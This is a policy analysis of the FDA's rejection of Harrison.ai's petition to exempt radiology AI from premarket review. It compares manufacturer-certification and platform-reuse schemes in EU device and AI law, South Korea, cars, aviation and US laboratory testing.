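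Harrison.ai could also fairly say that it was not asking for deregulation across the board. The affected product codes made up about 15 percent of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, and the standards for those products would not have changed. The proposal would have changed who decided, before sale, whether a product met those standards.

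The comparison with Europe comes largely from companies that would gain from the exemption, and the fact that products sold there detect more kinds of findings doesn't show that European patients do better. But if the products work, delay keeps patients from benefiting, and none of the four factors accounts for this. It is harder to judge whether a company's past clearance gives enough reason to expect that its next product will work.

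### A precedent from genetic testing

The FDA had accepted that inference once before. In November 2017 it announced that a company selling genetic health risk tests directly to consumers could add tests without further review after a single initial one. These tests tell customers whether they carry variants linked to particular diseases. Citeline's *US FDA Implements 'Firm-Based' Regulatory Approach To DTC Genetic Health Risk Tests* traces the idea to the agency's handling of 23andMe earlier that year, and Werner (2017), in *Digital Health*, describes it as an extension of the precertification model. The FDA finalized the exemption in *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification* (2018), and its *Direct-to-Consumer Tests* page still describes the policy as applying to most additional tests of this kind.

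A professional organisation objected that a single review could assess only the tests a company had at the time. The FDA answered that its rules already set the standard that every later test must meet. A company may report a variant only if its test for that variant is at least 99 percent accurate. The FDA reasoned that a company that has shown it can reach that level for one test can also reach it for similar tests. Companies must also show that at least 90 percent of ordinary users understand each key point about the test and its results. The exemption excludes several of the riskier uses, including prenatal testing, predicting reactions to drugs, and cancer tests that might lead to harmful treatment.

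The precedent is real, but it depends on conditions that radiology software mostly lacks. A laboratory that reads one variant accurately will probably read the next by much the same method, and it must meet the same accuracy threshold each time. A company whose software finds blocked arteries on brain scans, however, needs new scans and new expertise to find lung tumours, and no single accuracy threshold would suit both tasks.

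### Why the FDA refused

The FDA's central argument in its letter, which Carey quotes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that holding a 510(k) clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop even the cleared device. The company might, for instance, have hired another firm to build it. Even a skilled company might not follow the same processes next time. The FDA said Harrison.ai had supplied no evidence to the contrary.

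Developers also have to redo much of the work for a new use. The letter mentions the clinical expertise needed to understand how doctors will use the software, the methods for collecting a representative set of scans, and the choice of reference standard, which is how developers establish the right answer for each scan. A suspected cancer may require a biopsy, while another kind of scan may be enough for a blocked artery. The FDA applied the same reasoning within the petition's group of three, because testing whether software finds abnormalities differs from testing how well it scores one that the user has already marked.

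According to the letter, the FDA had placed a hold on every 510(k) that it went on to clear under one product code over several years. A hold stops the review clock while the company answers the FDA's questions. The reasons always included problems with performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

This is evidence against the petition, but weaker than it first appears. If every submission went on hold, experienced companies were no more likely than newcomers to avoid one, but their submissions may still have had fewer or smaller problems. The figure also covers only products that the FDA eventually cleared, so it doesn't show how many holds caught something dangerous and how many led only to better documentation of the same product. Carey's account omits the product code and the number of submissions.

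The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice when the software went wrong, which bears on the third factor. When software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the mark is correct without a biopsy. A missed cancer is even harder to notice, because nothing may prompt a second look until the patient falls ill.

The FDA was also unwilling to rely on monitoring after launch. Under the petition, each company would have assessed its own product's risk and decided whether its monitoring plan was proportionate, and the agency would have had no way to evaluate the individual plans. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, the agency argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that it could not legally grant it. The 2018 order suggests that the link to a company's earlier clearance was not itself the legal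 obstacle, since the FDA can exempt a type of device and limit the exemption to makers it has reviewed. But it must first find that the later reviews are unnecessary for safety and effectiveness.

### What radiologists wanted

The Radiological Society of North America opposed the petition. The RSNA (2026) argued that relying on a developer's track record risks "conflating engineering capability with clinical validity". A company may write excellent software and still build a model that fails on patients unlike those in its training data. The society also pointed out that the exemption would have covered entirely new products, built on new kinds of model, as well as updates, and let them into clinics without review.

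The American College of Radiology was less hostile, neither endorsing nor flatly opposing the petition. Most of its letter covered how to tighten the exemption if the FDA granted it. Its members doubted that one clearance showed that a company had a mature quality system. They also foresaw companies making "strategic" submissions, clearing a simple product mainly to unlock exemptions for more complex ones.

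To prevent this, the College suggested matching the earlier clearance to the new product much more closely. Experience with software for chest CT scans could count towards software for abdominal CT scans, but experience with software for two-dimensional chest X-rays should not count towards software for three-dimensional CT. Clearance of a narrow, conventional model also should not exempt a product built on a foundation model, unless the product did a similarly narrow task. The College also proposed that the FDA could assess or audit a manufacturer before its first exemption, and that companies could put much of the evidence they would otherwise send in a 510(k) into a master file. With those changes, the scheme would have looked much like precertification.

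Its letter also pointed out that when radiologists disagree with the AI, they usually write the report as they see fit and don't tell the FDA. Complaint databases therefore miss most such errors, and a company's clean record may mean only that nobody reported its mistakes. The Department of Health and Human Services had already relied on reports of injuries and malfunctions in January 2021, when it proposed to end 510(k) review for a range of products it judged safe enough, including radiology AI. It withdrew the plan in April under a new administration, conceding that it had published the plan "without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

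Accounts differ on how the comments divided. Harrison.ai says that 48 people and organisations commented, and Carey reports that a majority of the more than 45 comments were opposed. Innolitics examined 20 and found six in support, six opposed and eight in favour of an exemption under stricter conditions. Carey's and Innolitics's findings are compatible if conditional supporters count as opponents of the petition as written, which would make 14 opponents among the 20. Even that count takes some judgement, since Innolitics describes the American College of Radiology as an opponent.

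Companies disagreed about the petition. RevealDx, a vendor that had recently won a clearance, asked the FDA to reject it entirely. Lunit supported it and said one advantage was that the exemption would keep out "unproven manufacturers". That may be good for safety, but it would also have helped Lunit, because a newcomer with better software would have waited months for a review while an established rival went straight to market.

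### Harrison.ai's reply

Harrison.ai read the figure on holds differently, suggesting that if every submission fails at first, including those from experienced companies, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The company now wants the agency to accept tests of the software alone as the main evidence, instead of the studies with many radiologists, and to give more weight to data from other countries. It also wants the FDA to count time saved by radiologists as a clinical benefit. The FDA had suggested predetermined change control plans as another way to get some of what the petition sought, but Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't change the standard of evidence.

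The company has a point, but the published figure doesn't show whether it is right. We would expect every submission to be put on hold if companies habitually submit weak tests, but also if reviewers habitually ask for more than they need. Harrison.ai proposed measuring how often manufacturers drop findings or narrow a product's use in response to reviewers. The FDA tracks refusals and withdrawals, but the company says the agency does not systematically track these changes. If they were recorded, someone could check whether the dropped findings performed badly, perhaps in countries where the full product is on sale.

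Meanwhile, the ordinary route has remained open to more ambitious software. In September 2026 DeepHealth obtained a 510(k) clearance for a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a Breakthrough Device Designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). This designation gives promising devices closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but it does not permit companies to sell them.

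### How much a clearance reveals about a company

A rough calculation shows that a single clearance is weak evidence that a company is careful. About six in seven of the 510(k) submissions discussed earlier were cleared. That is roughly the rate we would see if half of all companies were careful and won clearance 95 percent of the time, while the careless half won it 77 percent of the time. In that case, learning that a company has one clearance should raise an assessor's estimate of the probability that it is careful from 50 percent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.77), or about 55 percent. The evidence is weak partly because the review process lets a careless company answer questions and repair its submission until it passes.

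An appraisal could provide better evidence than a clearance because it examines the company directly. If careful companies passed 90 percent of the time and careless ones 30 percent, a pass would raise the probability that a company is careful from 50 to 75 percent. A company would need five or six clearances to provide as much reassurance, even if each counted as independent evidence. Harrison.ai had eight, but its petition would have required only one.

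However, the figures for the appraisal are invented, and the precertification pilot never measured the real ones. If careless companies passed 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they had learned which records to show, an appraisal would be slightly weaker evidence than a single clearance. Appraisers can still examine the company as it is now, whereas a clearance may date from before half the engineers left. They can also find specific weaknesses that a yes-or-no decision doesn't show.

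### The missing evidence on track records

No published study appears to have checked whether companies with good records go on to make better AI devices.

Grasel, Gorre and El Naqa (2026) made the nearest attempt in *PROACTIVE-AI*, training a model to distinguish 59 recalled AI devices from 1,243 that had not been recalled. The three features that most influenced its predictions were the manufacturer's identity, the number of patients in clinical trials and the number of predicates. The model was 98 percent accurate on devices held back for testing.

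The study's methods are too weak for this result to support judging companies. The researchers divided the devices at random instead of by date, so the classifier could learn from a company's later devices when predicting whether earlier ones were recalled. The recalled and unrecalled devices came from two datasets with different columns, and the researchers used a language model to fill in missing entries, mostly for the recalled devices. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise which dataset a device came from. The test set also had only about a dozen recalled devices.

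*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* examined whether recalls were linked to missing clinical validation or to the manufacturer being publicly traded. It did not examine the manufacturer's earlier record.

Recalls are an awkward measure in any case. Like rollbacks, they may be more common at vigilant companies, which find more of their own faults. They are also rare. In AuntMinnie's thirty-year count, only about 690 devices came after a company's first. If roughly 4.5 percent of those were recalled, as in the data that Grasel and colleagues used, a researcher would have about 31 recalls to study. For the types of software in the petition, there would probably be fewer than ten. Even the full set would be too small to show a modest effect, though it might show a large one.

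A better study would follow companies over time and compare their later products with newcomers' products of the same type, ideally on scans that none of the companies had seen. The FDA could start with its own files, which record what reviewers found wrong with each submission. If experienced companies' submissions had markedly fewer serious problems, even though all of them went on hold, that would be the evidence Harrison.ai's petition lacked.

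### What the refusal means for manufacturer certification

Several of the FDA's objections apply to this petition but not to certification in general. Harrison.ai offered one old clearance as proof of competence, while a certification scheme would include an inspection of the company. The petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate monitoring plans, but a scheme could require the agency to approve them first. Certificates could also be limited to particular kinds of scan and disease, much as the American College of Radiology suggested.

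Those repairs would not answer every objection. An appraiser can confirm that a company has a good procedure for choosing a reference standard, but can't confirm in advance that it will choose the right one for a disease it has never worked on. And if doctors can't see the errors in an unreviewed product, certifying its maker won't help them do so. The precertification pilot had led in a different way to a similar conclusion about clinical performance, that appraisals could not generally replace product-specific review.

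These objections are strongest against new products. When the maker of the stroke software retrains its classifier, the disease, the users and the way of establishing the right answer can all stay the same, and the new version can be compared directly with the old one. The new version could still be worse, but the company's past work is much better evidence about it than about a first attempt at finding lung cancer. Harrison.ai asked for the freedom both to update existing products and to release new ones, and its case for updates was considerably stronger.

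## Manufacturer certificates already in use for devices, vehicles, aircraft and laboratories

Europe already routinely allows part of what Harrison.ai asked the FDA to allow. A company that sells moderate-risk devices there can often add a similar one before anyone outside the company has reviewed the new device's documentation. The company must first pass an audit, however, whereas Harrison.ai would have relied on an earlier clearance. Carmakers, aircraft designers and medical laboratories work under comparable arrangements, some of them decades old.

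### Auditing the company and sampling its files

The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess companies and products. The body's auditors visit the manufacturer and, where appropriate, its suppliers. They examine how the company controls design, manages risk, evaluates clinical evidence, handles changes and monitors products after sale. At least one auditor must have experience of assessing the technology. A company that passes receives a quality management system certificate, which lasts up to five years.

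The notified body examines riskier classes of device more closely. Each device has a technical file that describes its design and contains the test results and clinical evidence. The notified body reads this file before sale for every device in class III, the riskiest class, and for most implants in class IIb, the next class down. For other class IIb devices and for class IIa devices, it reads a sample of the files.

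In its *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019), the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of the member states, explains how to choose the sample. Before issuing the certificate, the notified body should read at least one file from each group of similar class IIb devices and from each broader category of class IIa devices. It should then read at least one file a year. By the time the certificate expires, these yearly reviews should have covered every group and category again, and 15 percent of the devices in each. For a company's first certificate under the regulation, this share may fall to 5 percent. The notified body assesses a sampled file as thoroughly as it would a class III file.

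Suppose a company has 40 class IIb devices in four groups of ten. The notified body reads four files before certifying the company and, rounding up, another eight over the next five years, leaving 28 unread. If one device has a serious fault that its file would reveal, a random sample of 12 has a 30 percent chance of including it. If the company's work is generally poor and three in every ten files have such a fault, the chance of including at least one is over 99 percent. Real samples aren't random, because notified bodies give priority to novel devices, and a reader can miss a fault. But the arithmetic shows that sampling is much better at detecting poor work across a company than a fault in one particular device.

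The certificate helps a company most when it expands its range. The company must get approval for a substantial change to its quality system or to the range of devices covered. The MDCG defines that range by groups and categories, so a new device in a group already covered does not extend it. The notified body updates its sampling plan but does not have to read the new device's file before the device goes on sale. A company that enters a new group must first submit at least one file from that group.

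The rules for changing an existing device also depend on its class. For class III devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The regulation does not require this for most class IIa and IIb devices, whose makers apply their own audited procedures instead. The stroke software could be class III, since EU guidance gives software that diagnoses acute stroke from images for treatment decisions as an example of that class. If it only reorders the radiologist's queue, it might be class IIb. The retrained classifier would need the notified body's approval if the software is class III, but might not if it is class IIb.

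Auditors return at least once a year, and at least once every five years they arrive unannounced and test a sample of devices. As a rule, nobody may lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. These precautions matter because the manufacturer pays its notified body, and because a French breast implant maker deceived its auditors for years, as a later section discusses.

The European Union may soon rely even more on company audits. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, reports that notified bodies would no longer have to systematically sample the files of lower- and medium-risk devices after issuing a certificate. Certificates would generally not expire, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*, though risk-based reviews and audits would continue. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health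 committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)).

In the example of the 40 devices, the notified body would then read four files instead of twelve, if the initial sample stayed the same. The chance of reading the file of a single faulty device would fall from 30 to 10 percent. The chance of spotting a company with faults in three out of every ten files would fall from over 99 to about 76 percent. This second loss is more worrying because the main purpose of sampling is to detect such companies.

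### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act will place a second set of requirements on many of the same companies. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to run a quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen elements the system must include. Most resemble elements of the FDA's precertification pilot, such as risk management, design control, testing, and clearly assigned responsibilities. Article 17 also covers data management, from collection and labelling to storage and deletion. None of the pilot's twelve elements dealt specifically with data, although a medical AI product depends heavily on the scans its maker chose for training.

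The assessment in the Act's Annex VII is much like the European device procedure. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body approves the provider's quality system, audits it periodically and assesses proposed changes to it. But under Annex VII the notified body also examines the technical file of every AI system, not just a sample, and it must assess any change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. It can demand access to the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model.

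Few providers will face that full procedure. According to VDE, a German technical organisation, it is compulsory for biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the provider has no suitable harmonised standard to apply. Providers of high-risk systems for hiring, education or credit scoring generally use internal control. In this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks its own quality system and technical file. No outsider examines the company or the product before sale, so the procedure involves neither manufacturer certification nor product clearance.

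Makers of medical AI follow the device regulation's procedure, with parts of Annex VII added. In answers published jointly with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, the MDCG (2025) confirmed that the sampling rules still apply to high-risk AI devices. A notified body may therefore certify a maker of class IIb software without reading the file on each AI product, while a face recognition provider under Annex VII must submit every system.

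The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and reinforced its assessment of manufacturers. The notified body that assesses a medical AI product must also assess the maker's Article 17 quality system and keep auditing it. The maker can combine this system with its existing one under the device regulation. The amendments did not add Annex VII's rule on approving changes to each AI system. The MDCG's answers predate the amendments and are not legally binding, but sampling probably still applies, since the amended text keeps the requirement that device makers follow the device procedure.

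None of this applies yet. The original start dates were August 2026 for systems in areas such as hiring and education, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A draft standard for the quality system appeared in October 2025. According to the law firm CMS, once the EU has adopted and cited the standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

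The medical requirements could still become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the overlapping duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 17. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet some quality system requirements in a simplified way. That could reduce the advantage that certification gives to large companies, provided that auditors can still get enough information from the simplified version.

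Certificates for AI in regulated products can last up to five years, and those for other high-risk systems up to four, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. Under the transition rules, a system already on sale when the new requirements start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The maker of the stroke software would therefore have a reason to release its retrained classifier before August 2028, or to delay a major improvement after that date.

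### South Korea's version of precertification

South Korea has enacted a scheme similar to one the FDA only piloted. A statute on innovative medical devices, in force since 2020, allows the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety to certify companies that make innovative device software. The ministry considers the company's staff, organisation and quality management. A certified company can omit some of the usual application material, but still needs permission for the product.

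The Digital Medical Products Act, most of which took effect in January 2025, covers digital devices more broadly. It also allows for certifying a manufacturer's system for managing its software, in return for lighter requirements. The Korean approach is closer to the FDA's streamlined review than to its plan to exempt some products. It avoids the legal problem that stopped the American pilot because the Korean legislature created a category for certified companies.

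### Software updates for cars

Carmakers, like developers of medical AI, can change a product's software after regulators have approved it and customers have bought it. Under UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020 and applied in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, regulators certify how the carmaker manages these updates.

A national approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the carmaker's software update management system. The carmaker must show that it can identify every software version, find the vehicles that need an update, confirm that the update is compatible with them, and work out which other systems in the car the update might affect. It must also have a process for deciding whether an update changes anything the authority approved. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check the carmaker at any time and withdraw the certificate if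 the system no longer meets the requirements.

A company with the certificate still needs approval for each vehicle type before it can sell cars of that type. The approval includes a check that the vehicle can receive updates safely. For example, if an over-the-air update fails, the car must be able to return to the earlier version or reach a safe state.

After that, whether the carmaker has to go back to the authority about an update depends on what the update changes. The carmaker can release a new map or music player without permission. If an update alters the braking or steering characteristics on which an approval rests, the carmaker has to return to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one. To track these changes, vehicles carry identification numbers for the software relevant to each approval, and the carmaker changes the number when an update affects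 that approval.

The same test would work quite well for some of the updates to the stroke software. The manufacturer would release the security patch immediately, because it should not affect the approved performance, and would send the new alert threshold back to the regulator. But Regulation 156 relies on the carmaker to make this distinction correctly, and the authority may not see an update that the carmaker has wrongly judged harmless. The carmaker must keep records of its decisions, so an assessor can at least find such mistakes later.

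In the United States, carmakers instead certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some vehicles and orders recalls afterwards.

### Aircraft designers that approve their own changes

European aviation law gives certified companies more authority than the schemes described so far. A company that designs large aircraft must hold a design organisation approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA examines the company's staff, procedures and design management system, including how it has designs checked against the requirements by people who did not do the original work. The approval has no fixed end date, but EASA continues to audit the company and can limit or withdraw the approval.

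With that approval, the company can use a procedure agreed with EASA to classify aircraft changes as minor or major, and can approve the minor ones itself. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, handling or anything else relevant to airworthiness. Moving a reading lamp would normally be a minor change, unlike redesigning a wing. Since 2019, EASA has also been able to let experienced companies approve certain major changes, within the limits of their approval.

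A new type of aircraft always needs a certificate from EASA, as do the remaining major changes. The agency decides which parts of a project to check, and how closely, based on how novel, complex and safety-critical the work is and how well the company has performed in that field before. This is the most direct use of a track record in any of these schemes. Unlike in Harrison.ai's proposal, the record only adjusts how much the regulator checks, and the regulator pays attention to a novel or critical design regardless of who made it.

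In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its work to companies. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a company such as Boeing sets up a unit of employees who review designs and make findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA decides which functions they may perform and can take the authority back. The employees represent the agency while doing this work, but the company pays their salaries, so the rules require the company to protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

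In both systems an employee of the manufacturer may sign off a change, but legally the European company uses its own privilege, while the American unit member exercises the government's authority. Unit members can also make findings on parts of an entirely new aircraft, not just on small changes. The FAA may therefore depend on the company's employees for some of the evidence behind its own certificate, a weakness that became notorious after the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

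Engineers can often calculate in advance whether a heavier seat will affect an aircraft's balance, but the maker of the stroke software has to test a retrained classifier to find out which patients it will miss. A rule that lets companies approve changes with "no appreciable effect" would therefore need to specify which tests can show this for AI.

### Laboratories that design their own tests

American medical laboratories have the greatest freedom to introduce new products. The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require a laboratory to hold a certificate before it tests patients' samples. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, a federal agency, runs the scheme. Certificates last two years. Every two years, inspectors from state agencies or approved private accreditors visit most laboratories that do complex work to check staff qualifications, records, equipment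 and quality control.

Many laboratories design their own tests, known as laboratory-developed tests, for use on their premises. Some include an algorithm, such as one that uses the activity of many genes to score the risk that a cancer will return. Before reporting results to patients, the laboratory must establish the test's accuracy, precision and other measures of technical performance. For many common tests, it must also take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends it samples with known contents. For others, it must check accuracy at least twice a year by a method it chooses.

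CLIA does not require laboratories to show that a test result is medically useful. A test might measure a gene perfectly even though the gene is only weakly linked to the disease. Laboratories also do not need federal permission to offer a new test, so patients may already be receiving results when inspectors first look at the evidence for it. New York State, however, reviews many of these tests before laboratories may use them on samples from the state.

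A company that sells a test kit to other laboratories, by contrast, usually needs FDA clearance or approval. For decades the FDA held that laboratory-developed tests were devices too, but generally chose not to enforce the device requirements for them.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end that policy in five stages over four years. Laboratories would have had to report harmful errors, register their tests and meet quality requirements, and many new tests would have needed review before use. The FDA did not plan to require premarket review for most tests already on the market, partly to avoid disrupting patients' care.

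Laboratory organisations sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule. The judge held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, while the device law covers physical products, and that Congress had dealt with laboratory services separately through CLIA. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it removed the rule from its regulations. The decision settled who has authority over these tests but did not depend on whether certifying laboratories protects patients as well as reviewing tests would.

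Evidence comparing laboratory-developed tests with FDA-approved ones is limited. In *Comparison of Laboratory-Developed Tests and FDA-Approved Assays for BRAF, EGFR, and KRAS Testing* (2018), Kim, Bartley, Bridge and colleagues compared 6,897 proficiency testing results for three genes that guide cancer treatment. Laboratory-developed tests and FDA-approved kits were both more than 97 percent accurate overall. More than 60 percent of the laboratories using approved kits had changed the approved procedure, for example to accept other types of sample.

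These results are reassuring about three well-understood genes, but they can't show that product review is unnecessary. Laboratories know when they are handling proficiency samples and may take more care with them. The study also measured whether laboratories could find a known mutation, not whether unreviewed tests look for things that matter. And because so many users of approved kits had modified them, the two groups it compared overlapped.

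Other evidence is less favourable to the laboratories. Pfeifer and colleagues, in *Reference Samples to Compare Next-Generation Sequencing Test Performance for Oncology Therapeutics and Diagnostics* (2022), sent the same reference samples to 19 laboratories and found that performance varied considerably. The FDA cited the study in support of its rule. In 2015 the agency had published 20 case studies of laboratory-developed tests that it believed had harmed or could have harmed patients. Those cases show that serious failures happen under CLIA, but the FDA chose them because they were failures, so they can't be used to determine how common such failures are or whether FDA-reviewed tests fail less often.

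### Where product review disappears

| Scheme | Who assesses the company | What the company may do without further permission | What product check remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU devices, classes IIa and IIb | Notified body | Add devices to groups or categories already covered | A sample of files, some read after sale |
| EU AI Act, medical devices (from August 2028) | Notified body | Much the same as under the device rules | Sampled files, with access to data and further tests |
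| EU AI Act, hiring, education and credit (from December 2027) | The provider itself | Sell a new system | No outside check before sale |
| South Korea, device software | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety | Submit less material | Permission for the product |
| UN Regulation 156, cars | Approval authority | Release updates that leave approved characteristics alone | Approval of the vehicle type and of updates that affect it |
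| EU design organisation approval, aircraft | EASA | Approve minor changes and certain major ones | EASA certifies new types and other major changes |
| US delegation, aircraft | FAA | Make delegated findings on the FAA's behalf | The FAA keeps the findings it has not delegated |
| CLIA, laboratory-developed tests | Federal or state inspectors, or accreditors | Offer a new test | No federal review before use |

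Only two of these schemes let a company launch an entirely new high-risk product with no outside review of any product in its range. One is internal control under the AI Act, where the main risks are to people's jobs, education and access to credit. The other is CLIA, which covers tests that can determine whether a cancer patient receives a particular drug. Neither offers much support for doing the same with medical AI, because the AI Act's procedure hasn't started and CLIA's treatment of new tests results more from how Congress divided responsibilities than from any finding that the risk is low.

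The European device scheme drops advance review for some new products, but only if they are in the middle risk classes and similar to products that the notified body has sampled. The schemes for cars and aircraft still require approval for each new type and mainly relax the rules for later changes. Regulators with long experience of certifying companies have therefore tended to trust those companies with limited changes to products the regulators have already examined. However, cars and aircraft have clearer approved characteristics than most medical AI, which makes it easier to judge a change to them.

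## Certifying a shared platform once and reusing the result

The car and aviation industries also save work by reusing assessments of individual parts. One type of chip may control the brakes in a dozen car models, and one operating system may run the displays in several kinds of aircraft. Once an assessor has examined such a part thoroughly, later reviewers can concentrate on how it fits into each product. The maker of the stroke software might hope to reuse assessments of its image intake and its foundation model, which it already uses in other imaging products.

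### Guarantees and conditions of use

The assessor first states what the platform guarantees and under what conditions. For the image intake, the guarantee might be that the software rejects every incomplete scan and converts complete ones without altering the picture. The conditions might be that scans arrive in the standard medical file format, their slices are no more than 5 millimetres thick, and the product runs version 3.2 of the intake.

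A product's maker then shows that those conditions hold, for instance by checking the scanner settings at each hospital. It tests only what the guarantee doesn't cover, such as whether the finished software finds strokes.

Sometimes a condition of the guarantee isn't met. A hospital that records 8-millimetre slices may get good results, but nobody has checked. The maker can't cite the existing guarantee for that hospital, so it must either turn the hospital away, test the intake on thick slices itself, or ask the assessor to extend the guarantee.

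Engineers overlooked such conditions when they reused software in the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. The navigation software had worked well in Ariane 4, but the new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster. As a result, one number grew too large for the space the software had reserved for it, and the navigation computers shut down. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the software against Ariane 5's flight path.

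Small lapses in meeting a guarantee's conditions also add up. If a guarantee depends on ten independent conditions and makers meet each one 98 percent of the time, all ten hold in only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, of products, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the rest. A platform is safer if it checks its own conditions wherever possible. For example, the intake could refuse scans with thick slices.

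Checking conditions also reduces the saving. In the earlier cost example, each review saved 40 units and certification paid off from the eighth review. If reviewers spend 10 units per product on these checks, the saving falls to 30 units and the assessment breaks even only at ten products. A popular platform could reach ten products quickly because many companies can build on it, but one company's private platform might never reach that number.

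### Brake chips and cockpit software

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle will contain it is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier has to make assumptions about the vehicle. A chip maker might assume that a fault in its chip could cause a serious crash, which determines how rigorously it must develop the chip. It might also assume that a separate circuit will shut off the motor within 20 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. It designs and tests the chip on those assumptions and lists them for its customers.

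A carmaker that buys the chip must compare each assumption with its own design. If its circuit takes 50 milliseconds, longer than the supplier assumed, the carmaker can install a faster one, show that 50 milliseconds is fast enough in its vehicle, or ask the supplier to change the chip. It must also analyse the dangers of the vehicle as a whole, because the supplier can't know whether a motor will cut out in a car park or on a motorway.

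The regulator is more involved in American aviation. In Advisory Circular 20-148, published in 2004, the FAA explained how a supplier can earn credit for a reusable software component, such as an operating system or a communications library. The FAA examines the component while approving the first aircraft or piece of equipment that contains it, since it doesn't approve software separately. It can then give the supplier a letter accepting the component for reuse.

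The supplier states whether the component fully meets each objective in DO-178, the industry's software standard, partly meets it or leaves it to the customer. The next company that uses the same version doesn't have to repeat the work for the objectives the component fully meets. It must complete the rest, which usually includes testing on its own hardware, and respect the limitations the supplier has listed.

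This division of credit would have helped reviewers in the precertification pilot, who received appraisal summaries that left them with more questions. Reviewers who can see which objectives the supplier has met and which it has left to the customer know what to examine. The FAA's practice of first examining the component inside a real system also helps, because assessors can see how other parts use it.

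But both industries rely on requirements that engineers can state precisely. An operating system can guarantee a program 5 milliseconds of processor time in every 50, and an assessor can check that it does. Such requirements are much harder to write for a model that interprets scans or answers patients' questions.

### The FDA's proposed file on a foundation model

The FDA raised the question of shared models in its 18 August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper has 30 pages and 26 numbered questions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The questions cover risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards, foundation models, and agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page states that the paper is not guidance,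 changes no policy, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

A company that builds a device on another company's model may know little about how the supplier trained the model or where it fails. The supplier may not want to reveal this to its customers, some of whom may also be competitors. The FDA therefore asked whether model developers could submit the information directly to the agency in a "Foundation Model Device Master File". Submission would be voluntary and would use the existing device master file programme, where the FDA had also planned to keep its precertification appraisals.

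The law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), lists what a file could contain: the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, the uses the developer supports, safety guardrails, known limitations and failures, results on health care benchmarks, and performance for different groups of patients. The developer could also commit to giving notice of updates and indicate whether audit logs, the records of what the model did, are available. Some of this already appears in model cards, the short descriptions developers often publish with their models. The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card for a finished device.

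To use the file, a device maker would get the model developer's permission and cite the file in its submission. FDA reviewers could then read the file's confidential information alongside the evidence about the device, though the device maker might never see that information. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to gel capsules for medicines. A capsule manufacturer may want to keep its ingredients secret from the drug company, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

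The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Innolitics quotes the FDA as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." A general model has no intended use of its own, and the danger of a wrong answer depends on what a product does with that answer. The FDA's examples range from low-risk advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy to starting an order for clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke patient without a clinician's involvement, and the same model could be used for both.

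The proposed master file would do much less than certify a platform, because it would only hold information. The FAA's letter records that someone has examined a component and accepted specific parts of the work. If eight device makers cited the same master file, the model developer would write it once, but eight FDA review teams might each have to read it and could reach different conclusions. The FDA could reduce this repetition by keeping a shared assessment of each file, which would be closer to platform certification.

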